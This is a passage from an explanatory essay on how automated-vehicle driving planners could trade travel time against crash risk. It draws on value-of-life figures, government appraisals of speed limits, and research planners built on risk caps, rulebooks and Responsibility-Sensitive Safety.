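The exponent *η* is the *income elasticity* of the VSL, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, people with half the income have half the VSL. If it is above 1, the VSL falls faster than income, which is plausible where people need nearly all their money for food and housing and have little left for small reductions in risk.

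The US Department of Transportation (2013) used an income elasticity of 1.0 to project its value of a statistical life into the future. It expected median real wages to grow by 1.07% a year, so a small error in the elasticity would hardly have changed the projection. The same error would matter much more if the elasticity were used to estimate a value for a country with a tenth of America's income.

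The next table adapts the 2024 American values to such a country, assuming that VTT falls in proportion to income, to $2.18 an hour, and that the roads are as dangerous as American ones.

| Elasticity of the VSL | VSL | Hours per life | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4.33 million | 1,990,000 | 70 km/h |
| 1.0 | $1.37 million | 628,000 | 88 km/h |
| 1.5 | $433,000 | 199,000 | 111 km/h |

Economists have used elasticities across this whole range, and the highest gives over six times as many deaths per kilometre as the lowest. Hours per life stays the same only when the VSL and VTT have the same elasticity.

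In León and Miguel's study of travellers in Sierra Leone, the non-African group earned 59% more than the African group and had a VSL 60% higher. This rough comparison implies an income elasticity of almost exactly 1. But adjusting the American VSL for income would still have given the African travellers a value about 20 times what their choices implied. At an average American wage of roughly $35 an hour, the official VSL equals about 390,000 hours of pay, and the same number of hours at the African travellers' wage comes to nearly $12 million. An income adjustment cannot correct for a starting value that doesn't describe the people it is applied to, or for travellers who were wrong about which crossing was safe.

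### One driving system in many countries

A company that sells the same driving system in the United States and in a country with a tenth of the income has to decide which values of life and travel time to use. It could use each country's own values, the same money value of life everywhere, or the same number of hours of travel time per life everywhere.

One argument for using local values is that people should be able to make their own trade-offs. If a country's residents would rather arrive sooner than avoid a small risk, a foreign company has no obvious right to slow them down. Governments also use local values to appraise their roads, and cars that used very different values would undo some of their decisions. For example, a road authority might straighten a bend to save time, but the cars might still take it as slowly as before.

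But a local value often depends on how the research happened to be done. Under the official figures in the table, a car would accept four times as much risk per minute saved for a British commuter as for an American one, and it is hard to believe that their preferences differ that much. Cars would change speed less at borders if every country used the same survey. Under the VALOR figures, for example, a car crossing from Belgium into France would slow down by less than 4%.

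Using one money value of life everywhere would put the same price on every death, but the effect on speed would depend on the value of time. If the company used the American VSL with local values of time, hours per life in the poorer country would be ten times as high and the best speed would fall from 88 to about 56 km/h. People there would have much safer cars than Americans, but their journeys would take over half as long again, and many might go back to driving themselves or riding motorcycles. If the company used the American VTT as well, hours per life would be the same everywhere.

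A common ratio in hours seems the best of the three for choosing a speed, because the choice is mainly between time and risk, and neither has to be converted into money. An extra hour in a car takes up as much of a poor person's day as a rich person's. The speed could also vary with road conditions. If a country's roads were five times as deadly at a given speed, the best speed would drop from 88 to about 64 km/h, without anyone deciding that its people's lives were worth more or less.

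A company could use one ratio for time and risk but would still need local prices to decide how much to spend on the vehicle, because fuel, repairs and better sensors cost money, and a poor country has more urgent uses for that money. People may also differ in how much they dislike sitting in traffic, for reasons unrelated to income.

Counting in hours also suggests a minimum value for a life, which is the number of hours the victim loses. A 40-year-old who would have lived to 80 loses about 350,000 hours by dying in a crash. A planner who values a life at 170,000 hours would accept that death to save travellers that much time in total, less than half of what the victim lost. A commuter might knowingly accept such a trade for their own risk, since many people give up some safety for convenience, but it would be much harder to justify to a pedestrian in any country.

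### One value within a country

Incomes differ within countries too, but most governments use a single VSL for everyone. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraisal, says that the official value is an average from representative samples of the population. The American guidance requires grant applicants to use national values for deaths and travel time, though it encourages them to use local data for much else.

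Suppose a driving system instead used local incomes, with an elasticity of 1, and people in one district earned four times as much as people in another. With the same passenger and equally dangerous streets, the car's best speed would be 32% higher in the poorer district, and the death rate there would be three times as high. Pedestrians there would not get cheaper housing or lower taxes in return.

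The best argument for letting values differ applies when people pay for their own safety. Suppose a compulsory safety device costs $1,000 and saves one life for every 10,000 cars fitted, or $10 million per life. A buyer with a VSL of $5 million would rather keep the money, and such buyers are poorer on average than those who would want the device. Nobody is charged for driving more slowly, so the argument is much weaker against a uniform value in a driving objective.

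In official practice, the value of time varies more between people than the value of life does. In the 1990s, the US Department of Transportation adopted one value of time for all local personal travel because, it explained, research had not reliably shown how income affected people's choices on local trips. For trips between cities, it let the value vary with the incomes of people who use each kind of transport. In 2023 dollars, an hour of personal travel is valued at $51.50 on a high-speed train, compared with $27.10 on an ordinary intercity trip.

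Transportation for America (2022), a campaign group, objects that tying the value of time to household income values a wealthy person's time above a minimum-wage worker's, and wants the government to replace the guidance. The objection is mostly wrong for local trips, because both people's time gets the same national value, but it is right for long-distance travel. If a planner used the value for high-speed rail passengers, the travel time valued as equal to one life would fall to about 256,000 hours.

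Britain's Department for Transport commissioned research on giving extra weight to benefits for poorer people, on the grounds that an extra pound matters more to them. The American guidance recommends no such weights, because they would require detailed data on who gains, who pays and how much each earns. According to the guidance, using national averages can partly or fully deal with the problem. National averages are probably enough for a car passing a row of parked vans, since the software would otherwise need the incomes of its passenger and of any child who might run out.

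### How an appraisal works

Governments combine these values in a *benefit-cost analysis*. The analyst describes what would happen without the project, forecasts what the project would change, puts a price on each change and converts future amounts to their value today. The analyst then compares the total benefits with the costs and considers anything that has no price.

The American training example from 2026 goes through these steps for a $50 million rail project, which would replace a level crossing with separate routes for cars and trains. At present, trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. With 1.52 people in the average car, the project would save about 18,500 hours a year:

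2/60 hours × 1,000 cars × 1.52 people × 365 days × $21.80 = $403,000 a year.

It would also prevent 0.7 deaths a year, if the next decade would otherwise be like the last:

0.7 × $13.7 million = $9.59 million a year.

The appraisal discounts future benefits at 7% a year. In present value, ten years of operation would bring $57.3 million in benefits against $40.8 million in construction costs, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4. The department would give this project its second-highest rating, because the highest requires a ratio of at least 2.

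Preventing deaths accounts for 96% of the benefits. If the VSL were divided by 3.4, the ratio of the American value to the British one in 2012, the benefit-cost ratio would be about 0.45 and the project would fail the test. The forecast of deaths matters just as much. A crossing with seven deaths in a decade has probably had some bad luck, so it might well have fewer in the next decade even if nothing were built.

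A driving objective does the same calculation for each manoeuvre, but it doesn't need discounting, because the time saved and the crash risk occur within the same few seconds.

### What is different about a speed limit

When a rule slows traffic, the added travel time is a cost and the deaths avoided are a benefit. The US Department of Transportation recognises that safety rules sometimes slow travel, and its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* says that every rule the department proposes, however small, needs an economic analysis.

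Alcaraz Carrillo de Albornoz, Molina Millán and colleagues (2021), in *Road speed limit matters*, extend the earlier formula for the best speed to find the best limit for a particular road. They add up the costs of travel time, crashes, fuel, tyres, greenhouse gases and air pollution at each speed limit and look for the lowest total. Fuel use, greenhouse gases and air pollution per kilometre are high in slow traffic, lower at moderate speeds and high again at motorway speeds. The method leaves out noise and road wear, which make up under 5% of the costs in Sweden and Norway.

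However, drivers don't always change their speed when a government changes the limit. Many will ignore a new limit that looks out of place on a wide, straight road, and in a traffic jam it has no effect. When limits rose by 10 mph in van Benthem's three western states, traffic sped up by only 3–4 mph. An automated car that always obeyed the limit would change its speed by the full 10 mph on a clear road. An appraisal based on human drivers would therefore understate the changes in both travel time and crash risk for a fleet of such cars. A limit that works well for people who treat it loosely could also be too low for software that obeys it exactly.

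Spain has lowered speed limits for reasons other than safety. In 2011 the national government temporarily cut the motorway limit from 120 to 110 km/h to save fuel and reduce the trade deficit. Madrid later began cutting the limit on its M-30 ring road from 90 to 70 km/h on days with high air pollution. Alcaraz Carrillo de Albornoz and colleagues suspect that the authorities did not always do a technical analysis first. Saving fuel and reducing pollution are good reasons to lower a limit, but an authority that considers only one of them can't tell whether it has slowed traffic too much or too little.

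### The Welsh 20 mph limit

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on built-up streets from 30 to 20 mph. The central estimate in the Welsh Government's appraisal had been a net cost of £4.5 billion over 30 years, mostly because journeys would take longer.

With the American values, a sum like this can come out negative. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph adds one minute to every mile. At 628,000 hours per life, and counting only deaths, that delay is worthwhile for a lone driver only if the lower limit prevents at least one death per 38 million miles. American drivers cause about one death per 83 million miles, so at that rate the limit would fail the test even if it prevented every death. To pass, a 20 mph limit would have to prevent many injuries, apply to streets with many people on foot, or bring other benefits such as quieter roads and more walking.

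Real drivers slowed by much less than 10 mph, which reduced the delay. Welsh ministers also argued that an extra minute or so on a typical trip would matter little to most people. Whether such small delays matter is also the dispute over the eleven seconds at the parked vans, but here billions of pounds depend on the answer.

Wales introduced the 20 mph limit despite the result of its appraisal. In the year after the change, casualties on Welsh roads with 20 and 30 mph limits were about a quarter lower than in the year before, though some of that fall might have happened anyway, since casualties vary from year to year. Nearly half a million people signed a petition against the limit, and in 2024 the government responded to public opposition by giving councils more freedom to return roads to 30 mph. It did so without a new appraisal.

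### Speed limiters for American trucks

In 2016 two US agencies, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, proposed that new trucks and buses weighing over 26,000 pounds should have a device to cap their speed. They considered three caps:

| Maximum speed | Estimated lives saved a year |
|---|---|
| 60 mph | 162–498 |
| 65 mph | 63–214 |
| 68 mph | 27–96 |

The agencies estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs at all three speeds. Slower trucks would spend more hours on the road, increasing wage costs and delaying freight, but would save more than $1 billion of fuel a year. The lowest cap would save the most lives and cause the longest freight delays.

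Truck drivers' groups objected that slow trucks among faster cars would cause crashes. The worry is reasonable, since accidents are more common where speeds vary more. The proposal stalled for years, and the agencies withdrew it in 2025, citing policy and safety concerns and gaps in the data that left the costs and benefits too uncertain.

The wide ranges in the table support the complaint about data. At 65 mph, the high estimate of lives saved is more than three times the low one. But uncertainty of this size is normal for speed rules, and dropping the rule also requires a judgement about the same uncertain numbers. The proposal matters for automated driving because the vehicle itself would have capped its speed, so a driver in a hurry could not have exceeded the cap.

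### German motorways

About 70% of Germany's motorway network has no speed limit, only a recommended maximum of 130 km/h. *An economic cost-benefit analysis of a general speed limit on German highways* (Thiedig, 2018) compared two motorways that cross into the Netherlands, where the limit was 130 km/h. It used speed measurements from 2015 to 2017 and accident records from 2005 to 2016, and counted travel time, casualties, fuel and emissions.

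A 130 km/h limit for cars would have produced a net benefit on both motorways. Even drivers would have benefited, because the fuel savings and added safety were worth more to them than the lost time. Thiedig suggests that drivers may not realise how much fuel high speeds use. If so, the speeds they choose are a poor guide to how much they value their time. German and Dutch motorways may differ in more than their speed limits, which weakens the comparison, but the result held when Thiedig varied the main assumptions.

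Thiedig reviews an earlier study of the state of Brandenburg that counted only crashes and travel time. It still found a net benefit of €5.3 million a year from a 130 km/h limit.

Germany's two largest parties ruled out a general speed limit, while the transport ministry described every road death as one too many in its road safety programme. Public support depended on the proposed limit. In 2015, 56% of Germans would have welcomed a limit of 150 km/h, but only 11% a limit of 100 km/h. By 2017, 52% supported a general limit of some kind. The coalition that took office in 2021 agreed not to introduce one.

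### When the result of an appraisal binds

These governments treated the appraisal as advice. Wales adopted a speed rule that failed its appraisal, while the United States and Germany turned down rules that passed. The British minister who gave Parliament the £1.14 million figure in 2002 said ministers also weighed the environment, the economy and other criteria when choosing transport investments. People have strong feelings about speed limits, which affect every trip they make. An average over the whole population also does not show who gains and who loses.

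Spending decisions follow the figures more closely. Under the American grant programme in the training example, the department can select a large project only after finding it cost-effective.

Rules about vehicle equipment are a closer parallel to driving software, because the buyer never has to decide how cautious to be on each trip. TRL's *Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies* (2024) assessed fitting British vehicles with seven packages of safety technology that the European Union already requires. It counted the cost of fitting the equipment and the effects on journey time, casualties and emissions from 2025 to 2039. The benefits were between 4.3 and 5.7 times the costs, so even a large error in the British VSL would be unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits. The margin is usually much narrower for speed limits, because they add a large and certain amount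 of travel time.

A government that copied its official values into a rule for driving software would therefore apply them more strictly than it does to its own speed limits. The software would follow the calculation on every street, including those where voters or ministers would have overruled it.

### American agencies in 2025 and 2026

Some American agencies have stopped pricing certain benefits. In May 2025, the Department of Transportation removed the money values for carbon dioxide from its guidance. Analysts can still count the fuel that slower traffic saves, but they no longer have a recommended value for the avoided emissions, which somewhat weakens the case for lower speeds.

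In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency went further and issued pollution limits for new gas turbines without putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that the estimates were too uncertain. The agency had put a money value on such deaths for decades, and preventing them had made up most of the benefits of many clean-air rules.

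The Department of Transportation still assigns a dollar value to preventing deaths. It published its $14.2 million value of a statistical life (VSL) in March 2026 and was still teaching grant applicants to use the 2024 figure that June. Crash deaths under an American driving rule would therefore still have an official dollar value, even if the rule's effect on deaths from air pollution had none.

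Uncertainty about the value of fatal risk is a poor reason to leave that value out of an appraisal. An agency can report a range, as the truck proposal did, and show whether the decision changes within it. HM Treasury warns that an appraisal with no value for fatal risk in effect treats safety as worth nothing. If an automated vehicle's planner counted travel time but gave no weight to the risk of death, and no rule or limit restrained it, only fuel, comfort and damage to the car would count against driving faster.

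## Safety limits used in place of a price

A planner can drive safely without putting a price on life if it has a *risk limit*, a level of risk that no plan may exceed however much time it would save. Some people prefer such limits to a price because they think it is wrong to weigh a stranger's life against other people's time.

### The case against trading lives for minutes

The best-known policy of this kind is Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997. Its long-term goal is that nobody dies or is seriously injured in road traffic. Its central principle is that society may not trade life and health for other benefits, including mobility. Since people will always make mistakes, road and vehicle designers have to make sure that ordinary mistakes aren't fatal.

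Vision Zero therefore bases speeds on what a human body can survive. It suggests 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians, 50 km/h where cars can hit each other from the side, 70 km/h where they can meet head-on, and 100 km/h or more only where neither kind of crash can happen. Under this approach, a car passing the parked vans should go slowly enough that a child who runs out would probably survive being hit, and the passenger has to accept however long the journey then takes.

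One philosophical argument for limits comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each objection must be one person's own, so a million travellers who each save a second can't combine those seconds to outweigh one pedestrian's objection to being killed. Dividing the value of a statistical life by the value of an hour, to find how many hours saved would offset one death, relies on combining time savings in this way.

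Applied strictly, this argument would rule out nearly all driving, since driving is certain to kill someone and no one's saved minutes matter as much as a death. Many contractualists therefore compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, when the risk to any one pedestrian is tiny and most pedestrians also benefit from cars. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a similar test, under which people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian who sometimes takes taxis has much more reason to accept some risk from them than a child whose street has become a shortcut for taxis the family never uses.

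Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on other grounds that reducing harm can't be all that matters. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An automated car could brake and let the crash happen, or it could ram the motorcyclist, killing one person to save many. If only total harm counted, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist, and Keeling thinks that is too much to require. But Keeling's formal model maximises an expected total, in which killing someone can count as worse than letting someone die. The example therefore supports a higher price on external risk at least as well as it supports a limit.

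### The price implied by a limit

Economists reply that any limit above zero still implies a price, as a 15 mph limit at the parked vans does. Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds 48 seconds to each kilometre. If the slower speed prevents five deaths per billion kilometres, travellers give up about 2.7 million hours for each life saved, more than four times the 628,000 hours implied by the official American values. Counting only deaths, a government that sets the limit at 30 has accepted giving up at least that much time per life saved. It has also chosen not to set a lower limit, although Hussain and colleagues estimate that about 5% of pedestrians hit at 30 km/h die.

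The same calculation works for a planner with a cap on risk. Driving 1% slower makes each kilometre take about 1% longer and, in the power model, cuts deaths by about *k*%. The time given up for the last life saved is therefore

hours per life = 1 ÷ (*k* × deaths per km × speed in km/h).

At 88 km/h, the car on the open road kills about 4.5 people per billion kilometres, and slowing it slightly adds roughly 630,000 hours of travel per life saved. If a regulator caps the death rate at half that level, the car has to slow to 74 km/h, and the last small reduction in speed adds 1.5 million hours per life saved.

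Economists are right that a risk limit implies a trade-off between travel time and lives, but the trade-off isn't constant. With software ten times as safe, the same limit would allow 132 km/h and imply only about 840,000 hours of travel time per life. An economist would call this variation wasteful, because slowing down more where it adds little delay, and less elsewhere, could save as many lives with less total delay. A defender of limits can answer that the aim is to guarantee each person a certain level of protection, and that this is worth some waste.

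A cap's effect also depends on its unit. Deaths per kilometre multiplied by speed is deaths per hour, so a cap on deaths per *hour* fixes the hours per life and has the same effect on speed as a price. Planners usually apply their caps to plans lasting a few seconds, which makes them caps on risk per unit of time. Such a cap may therefore work much like a price, even if an engineer chose it to avoid pricing lives.

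### Capping the chance of a collision

The simplest cap limits the probability of a collision. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that works this way. It compares the recent movements of nearby cars with manoeuvres learned from human drivers to estimate how likely each car is to turn, slow down or change lanes. It then searches through sequences of its own possible manoeuvres and calculates the chance of a near collision for each. It discards every sequence above the cap, chooses the remaining one that best meets its objective, carries out the first step and repeats the process.

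Huang and colleagues tested it in the CARLA simulator, with 1,000 trials for each setting. In one test, the car had to pass three slower cars on a two-lane road. With a cap of 0.1%, it took 24.67 seconds on average and never collided. With a cap of 1%, it took 23.19 seconds and succeeded in 99.8% of trials.

The looser cap therefore saved 1.48 seconds a trip but added one collision per 500 trips, or about 12 minutes saved per added collision. With time valued at $21.80 an hour, anyone who preferred the looser cap would be pricing a collision at no more than about $4.50. This estimate rests on only two collisions, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. A preference for the tighter cap would show only that the person priced a collision at more than $4.50.

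A cap on the probability of a collision does not account for its severity. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control*, instead cap expected severity, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by a measure of its severity based on the vehicles' kinetic energy. They ran 36 simulations in which another vehicle crossed the automated car's path, using two planners, six risk tolerances and three levels of uncertainty about the other vehicle's movements.

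One planner had to keep the worst possible outcome within the cap. It behaved almost identically at every tolerance because any worst-case collision exceeded even the loosest cap. When uncertainty was high, it stayed at least 20.3 metres from the other vehicle and sometimes drove backwards. The other planner weighted outcomes by their probability. At the same level of uncertainty, its closest approach fell from 10.5 metres at zero tolerance to 3.5 metres at the highest tolerance. A distance of 3 metres would have been a collision. This planner also kept much closer to its intended path and speed.

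The probabilistic planner still allowed some risk at "zero tolerance", because it estimated risk from a limited number of random samples and could miss a rare collision. With low uncertainty and zero tolerance, it passed within 3.3 metres, while the worst-case planner stayed 9.1 metres away.

### Ranking the rules, with safety first

Another approach ranks safety strictly above everything else. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced the *rulebook* in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), and used it on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a drive violates some requirement, and the rulebook ranks the rules by priority. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives examples such as keeping clear of pedestrians, obeying the speed limit and reaching the goal. Two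 rules may have equal priority or be unranked relative to each other.

When the planner compares two drives, a drive can make up for doing worse on one rule only by doing better on a more important one. If avoiding pedestrians ranks above reaching the goal, no amount of saved time can make up for a higher risk of hitting someone.

Supporters of limits want the more important rule to take strict priority, but this can keep the car from moving at all, just as an unlimited penalty on risk would. Staying parked nearly always does better on that rule, so the planner chooses it without taking the value of the journey into account.

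Wongpiromsarn solves this problem by giving each rule a threshold *γ* and a measure of risk *ρ*. The planner counts only the risk above the threshold:

violation = max(*ρ* − *γ*, 0).

All plans below a rule's threshold tie on that rule, so the choice between them can depend on less important rules, such as those for comfort and traffic flow. A cap on collision probability is a special case with two levels of priority, safety first and everything else second. Setting the threshold therefore means trading risk against time.

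In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that someone steps out whatever the car does. Slowing at all adds 0.9 percentage points, because a pedestrian may think the car is giving way, and braking hard adds another 1 point. The collision rule scores a crash by the square of the impact speed.

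| Plan | Chance of hitting someone | Impact speed | When the rulebook prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | A collision chance of up to 0.1% is acceptable |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | The worst possible impact must be below 15 m/s, but 13.2 is acceptable |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | No collision risk is acceptable, and the car must keep to the centre of its lane |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | – | No collision risk is acceptable, but moving over is |

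Any of the four plans can be the best, depending on how the designer measures risk and where the thresholds are. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no plan is best for everyone, but that the method at least makes the reasons for a choice explicit.

Some of the settings are much harder to defend than others. Judging plans by their worst outcome can favour slowing gently, even though that is ten times as likely to cause a collision as keeping going and, on Hussain and colleagues' curve, would be about six times as likely to kill someone. The 0.1% threshold isn't cautious either. It allows the vehicle to keep going to save a few seconds, with about a 1 in 2,700 chance of killing a pedestrian by the same curve. At the American value of life, that is an expected loss of about $5,000. The probabilities are invented for illustration, but the example shows that a threshold can be lenient even when the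 percentage looks small.

### Limits based on assumptions about other people

Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. Without using probabilities, it defines what other road users might reasonably do and requires the car to be able to avoid causing a crash as long as they stay within those bounds.

For following another car, the model assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably could. It also assumes that the automated car speeds up during its reaction time *ρ*, then brakes at a rate it can always achieve. (Here *ρ* is a time, not the measure of risk used above.) The minimum gap is

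*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *v*𝒻² ÷ 2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's acceleration while it reacts, *b* is its own braking, and *B* is the hardest braking expected from the car in front. The safe gap that Abouelazm and colleagues used in their penalty for tailgating has the same form.

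The formula contains no price and no probability of a crash, but somebody has to choose *ρ*, *a*, *b* and *B*. With both cars at 90 km/h and *a* at 2 metres per second squared, the gap varies widely:

| Reaction time | Own braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 4 | 8 | 78 m (3.1 s) |
| 0.5 s | 4 | 8 | 58 m (2.3 s) |
| 0.5 s | 6 | 8 | 30 m (1.2 s) |
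| 0.5 s | 6 | 6 | 17 m (0.7 s) |

A designer who picks the last row does not plan for a front car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If one does, the automated car will hit it at a relative speed of about 30 km/h, even if it reacts in time and doesn't accelerate first. Choosing the 58-metre gap instead adds about 1.6 seconds to a lone passenger's trip, a delay valued at about one cent. By Liu and colleagues' method, with the $60,000 crash used earlier, the longer gap is worthwhile if it prevents a crash on at least one trip in six million. The formula doesn't include how often drivers brake that hard, so it can't be used to tell whether the gap meets that threshold.

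Assumptions about pedestrians have even larger effects. Suppose the car passes the vans 1.5 metres away, reacts in half a second, brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and must stop before a child who comes out can reach its path. If the designer assumes that children walk out at 1 metre per second, the car can travel at up to about 16 mph. At 2 metres per second, the limit falls to 4 mph. At 3 metres per second, an easy run for a child, the car cannot move at all. To keep traffic moving, the designer has to treat a running child as outside the reasonable bounds, and the car would then count as blameless if it hit one.

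In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that the test should be whether the automated car could have avoided the crash, not who was to blame, because the victim is dead either way. This is a fair criticism of any limit that relies on assumptions about how people behave when nobody has checked how often people break them. But Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a practical advantage, because an inspector can measure a gap but can't directly observe a one-in-a-million chance.

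### Geisslinger's planner

Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich designed a planner that both caps and weighs risks. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets out the planner's principles for sharing risk among road users. Geisslinger fully describes the planner and tests it in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

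The planner generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds. For each trajectory, it estimates every road user's chance of being in a collision and multiplies it by the likely harm. Harm means the probability of a serious injury, estimated from American crash records using the vehicles' speeds and masses, the angle of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The planner then discards trajectories whose risk is above a set limit, the maximum acceptable level. It scores the rest on risk, progress and comfort, and chooses the one with the best overall score. If every trajectory is above the limit, it minimises risk alone.

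The risk part of the cost adds up three things: the average risk to all road users, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A fourth term gives less weight to people who break traffic rules, but the simulations couldn't test it. To set the weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey in which people made nine choices between two ways of sharing risk. The 247 usable responses gave mean weights of 53.5% for average risk, 11.7% for inequality and 34.7% for worst harm. Most respondents were men in their twenties and most were German, so the weights don't represent public opinion.

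Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them deliberately difficult. The table adds up the harm from all the collisions.

| What the planner counts | Harm inside the car | Harm to others | Of which pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit risk | 12.3 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 28.7 |
| Its own risk only | 9.0 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| Average risk only | 9.3 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 14.9 |
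| Equality only | 14.7 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 20.2 |
| Worst-off only | 16.3 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 27.9 |
| All three, with the survey weights | 9.5 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 15.2 |

Compared with a selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by more than half and raised harm inside the car by about 6%. Most of that benefit came from counting everyone's risk. Adding the equality and worst-off principles made little further difference. The worst-off principle did badly on its own, although respondents gave it a third of the weight. A planner that follows it may accept a much more likely crash to avoid the most violent one possible.

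With no cap, total harm was 15.2. Tightening the cap from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 reduced it to 12.0, but at 1 in a million it rose to 12.7. Geisslinger suggests that the simulation caused this rise. The other vehicles follow fixed paths and won't brake for a car that slows down, so a cautious car can be hit from behind. This also means the results can't show how much travel time a strict cap would add on a real road.

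In another test, the car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks approaching. It overtook when there was no cap on risk, because the penalty for going so slowly outweighed the danger, but stayed behind the scooter when risk was capped at 1 in 10 million.

Such a cap is less strict than it sounds, because it applies to only two seconds of driving at a time. A car that ran at the cap all the time would seriously injure someone about once every 5,600 hours. Waymo's comparison figures for human drivers imply roughly one crash with a serious injury or death per 4.7 million miles, or 230,000 hours at 20 mph. A sensibly designed car would not run at the cap constantly, so the cap mainly restricts the riskiest moments. The weights on risk, progress and comfort determine how the car drives the rest of the time.

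### Risk as each road user sees it

Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* points out that other people have different information. When an automated car overtakes through a driver's blind spot, it may predict exactly where both vehicles will be, while the driver does not know that it is about to cut in. A crash may also harm one party more than the other, as when a car hits a bicycle.

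The paper's planner calculates two risks for each encounter, one based on the automated car's uncertainty about the other road user and one based on its estimate of that road user's uncertainty about the car. An egoistic setting minimises only the car's own risk, an altruistic one minimises only the other road user's risk, and a collective one minimises the average of the two.

The test used 683 simulated scenarios, mostly turns at T-junctions, with some merging and motorway driving. Each scenario ran once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two, at low, moderate and high uncertainty about the automated car. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4–22.3%. The altruistic setting had the worst total risk, because it put the car in much more danger without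 consistently making others much safer.

The collective setting hardly slowed the car. In the same time, it travelled between 1.2% less far and 1.7% farther than with the egoistic setting, depending on the scenario and level of uncertainty. It merged into a narrow gap when others could easily predict its movements and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. If this holds on real roads, automated cars could remove some of the risk to other people with so little delay that doing so would be worthwhile at almost any value of travel time. That is far from certain, because the researchers chose the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the other vehicles in the simulation didn't respond to the automated car.

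### Positive risk balance

Limits can also apply to a whole fleet. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that authorities should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers now usually call this requirement a *positive risk balance*. The commission also wrote that people who create mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

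A fair comparison between an automated fleet and human drivers has to match the places, weather, vehicles and drivers. Koopman points out that a new robotaxi on good roads in fair weather should not be compared with an average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and twenty-year-old cars. Each software update or new city can also make the fleet's past record a poorer guide to its future safety.

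Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether an automated fleet is safer than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. If one death in five is a pedestrian, showing the same for pedestrian deaths alone would take about 1.25 billion miles.

Average risk can fall while the risk to pedestrians rises. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to people on foot. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. If every car were a robotaxi of this kind, 60 people would die, all of them pedestrians. The fleet would have a positive risk balance, but pedestrians would have good reason to object. The change would also count as an improvement under an objective that puts a single price on all deaths.

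Koopman proposes several limits and would require a vehicle to meet all of them, so doing very well on one would not make up for failing another. A fleet would have to be no more harmful overall than comparable human drivers. It would also have to avoid any substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group, drive defensively, and obey the rules of the road unless there was a good reason not to. Separate limits protect pedestrians better than an average does, but with so many possible groups, one will sometimes look worse off by chance.

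A positive risk balance also allows a wide range of speeds. A car with software ten times as safe could drive at 156 km/h on the open road before its deaths per kilometre matched those of today's car at 88 km/h.

### A price inside a cap

Prices and limits can work together, as in Geisslinger's planner. The planner removes plans whose risk exceeds a cap, then uses a price on risk and time to choose among the rest. On the open road, the car drives at the speed with the lowest total cost or the highest speed the cap allows, whichever is lower. The table uses the earlier prices and a cap of three deaths per billion kilometres.

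| Baseline risk of the software | Speed chosen by price | Highest speed under the cap | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human level | 88 km/h | 80 km/h | Cap |
| Half | 101 km/h | 95 km/h | Cap |
| A quarter | 116 km/h | 112 km/h | Cap |
| A tenth | 140 km/h | 141 km/h | Price |

The cap determines the car's speed while the software is relatively dangerous, and the price determines it once the software is safe enough. The cap applies more often when the price on life is low, so it also offers some protection against a badly set price. With only a cap, nothing would make a car within the limit slow down further, even if going slightly slower would prevent many deaths.

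A price and a limit can also apply to different people. Passengers' own preferences can set the price for the risk they face, while a cap on the risk to people outside the vehicle gives pedestrians a level of protection that can't be traded away to save others time.

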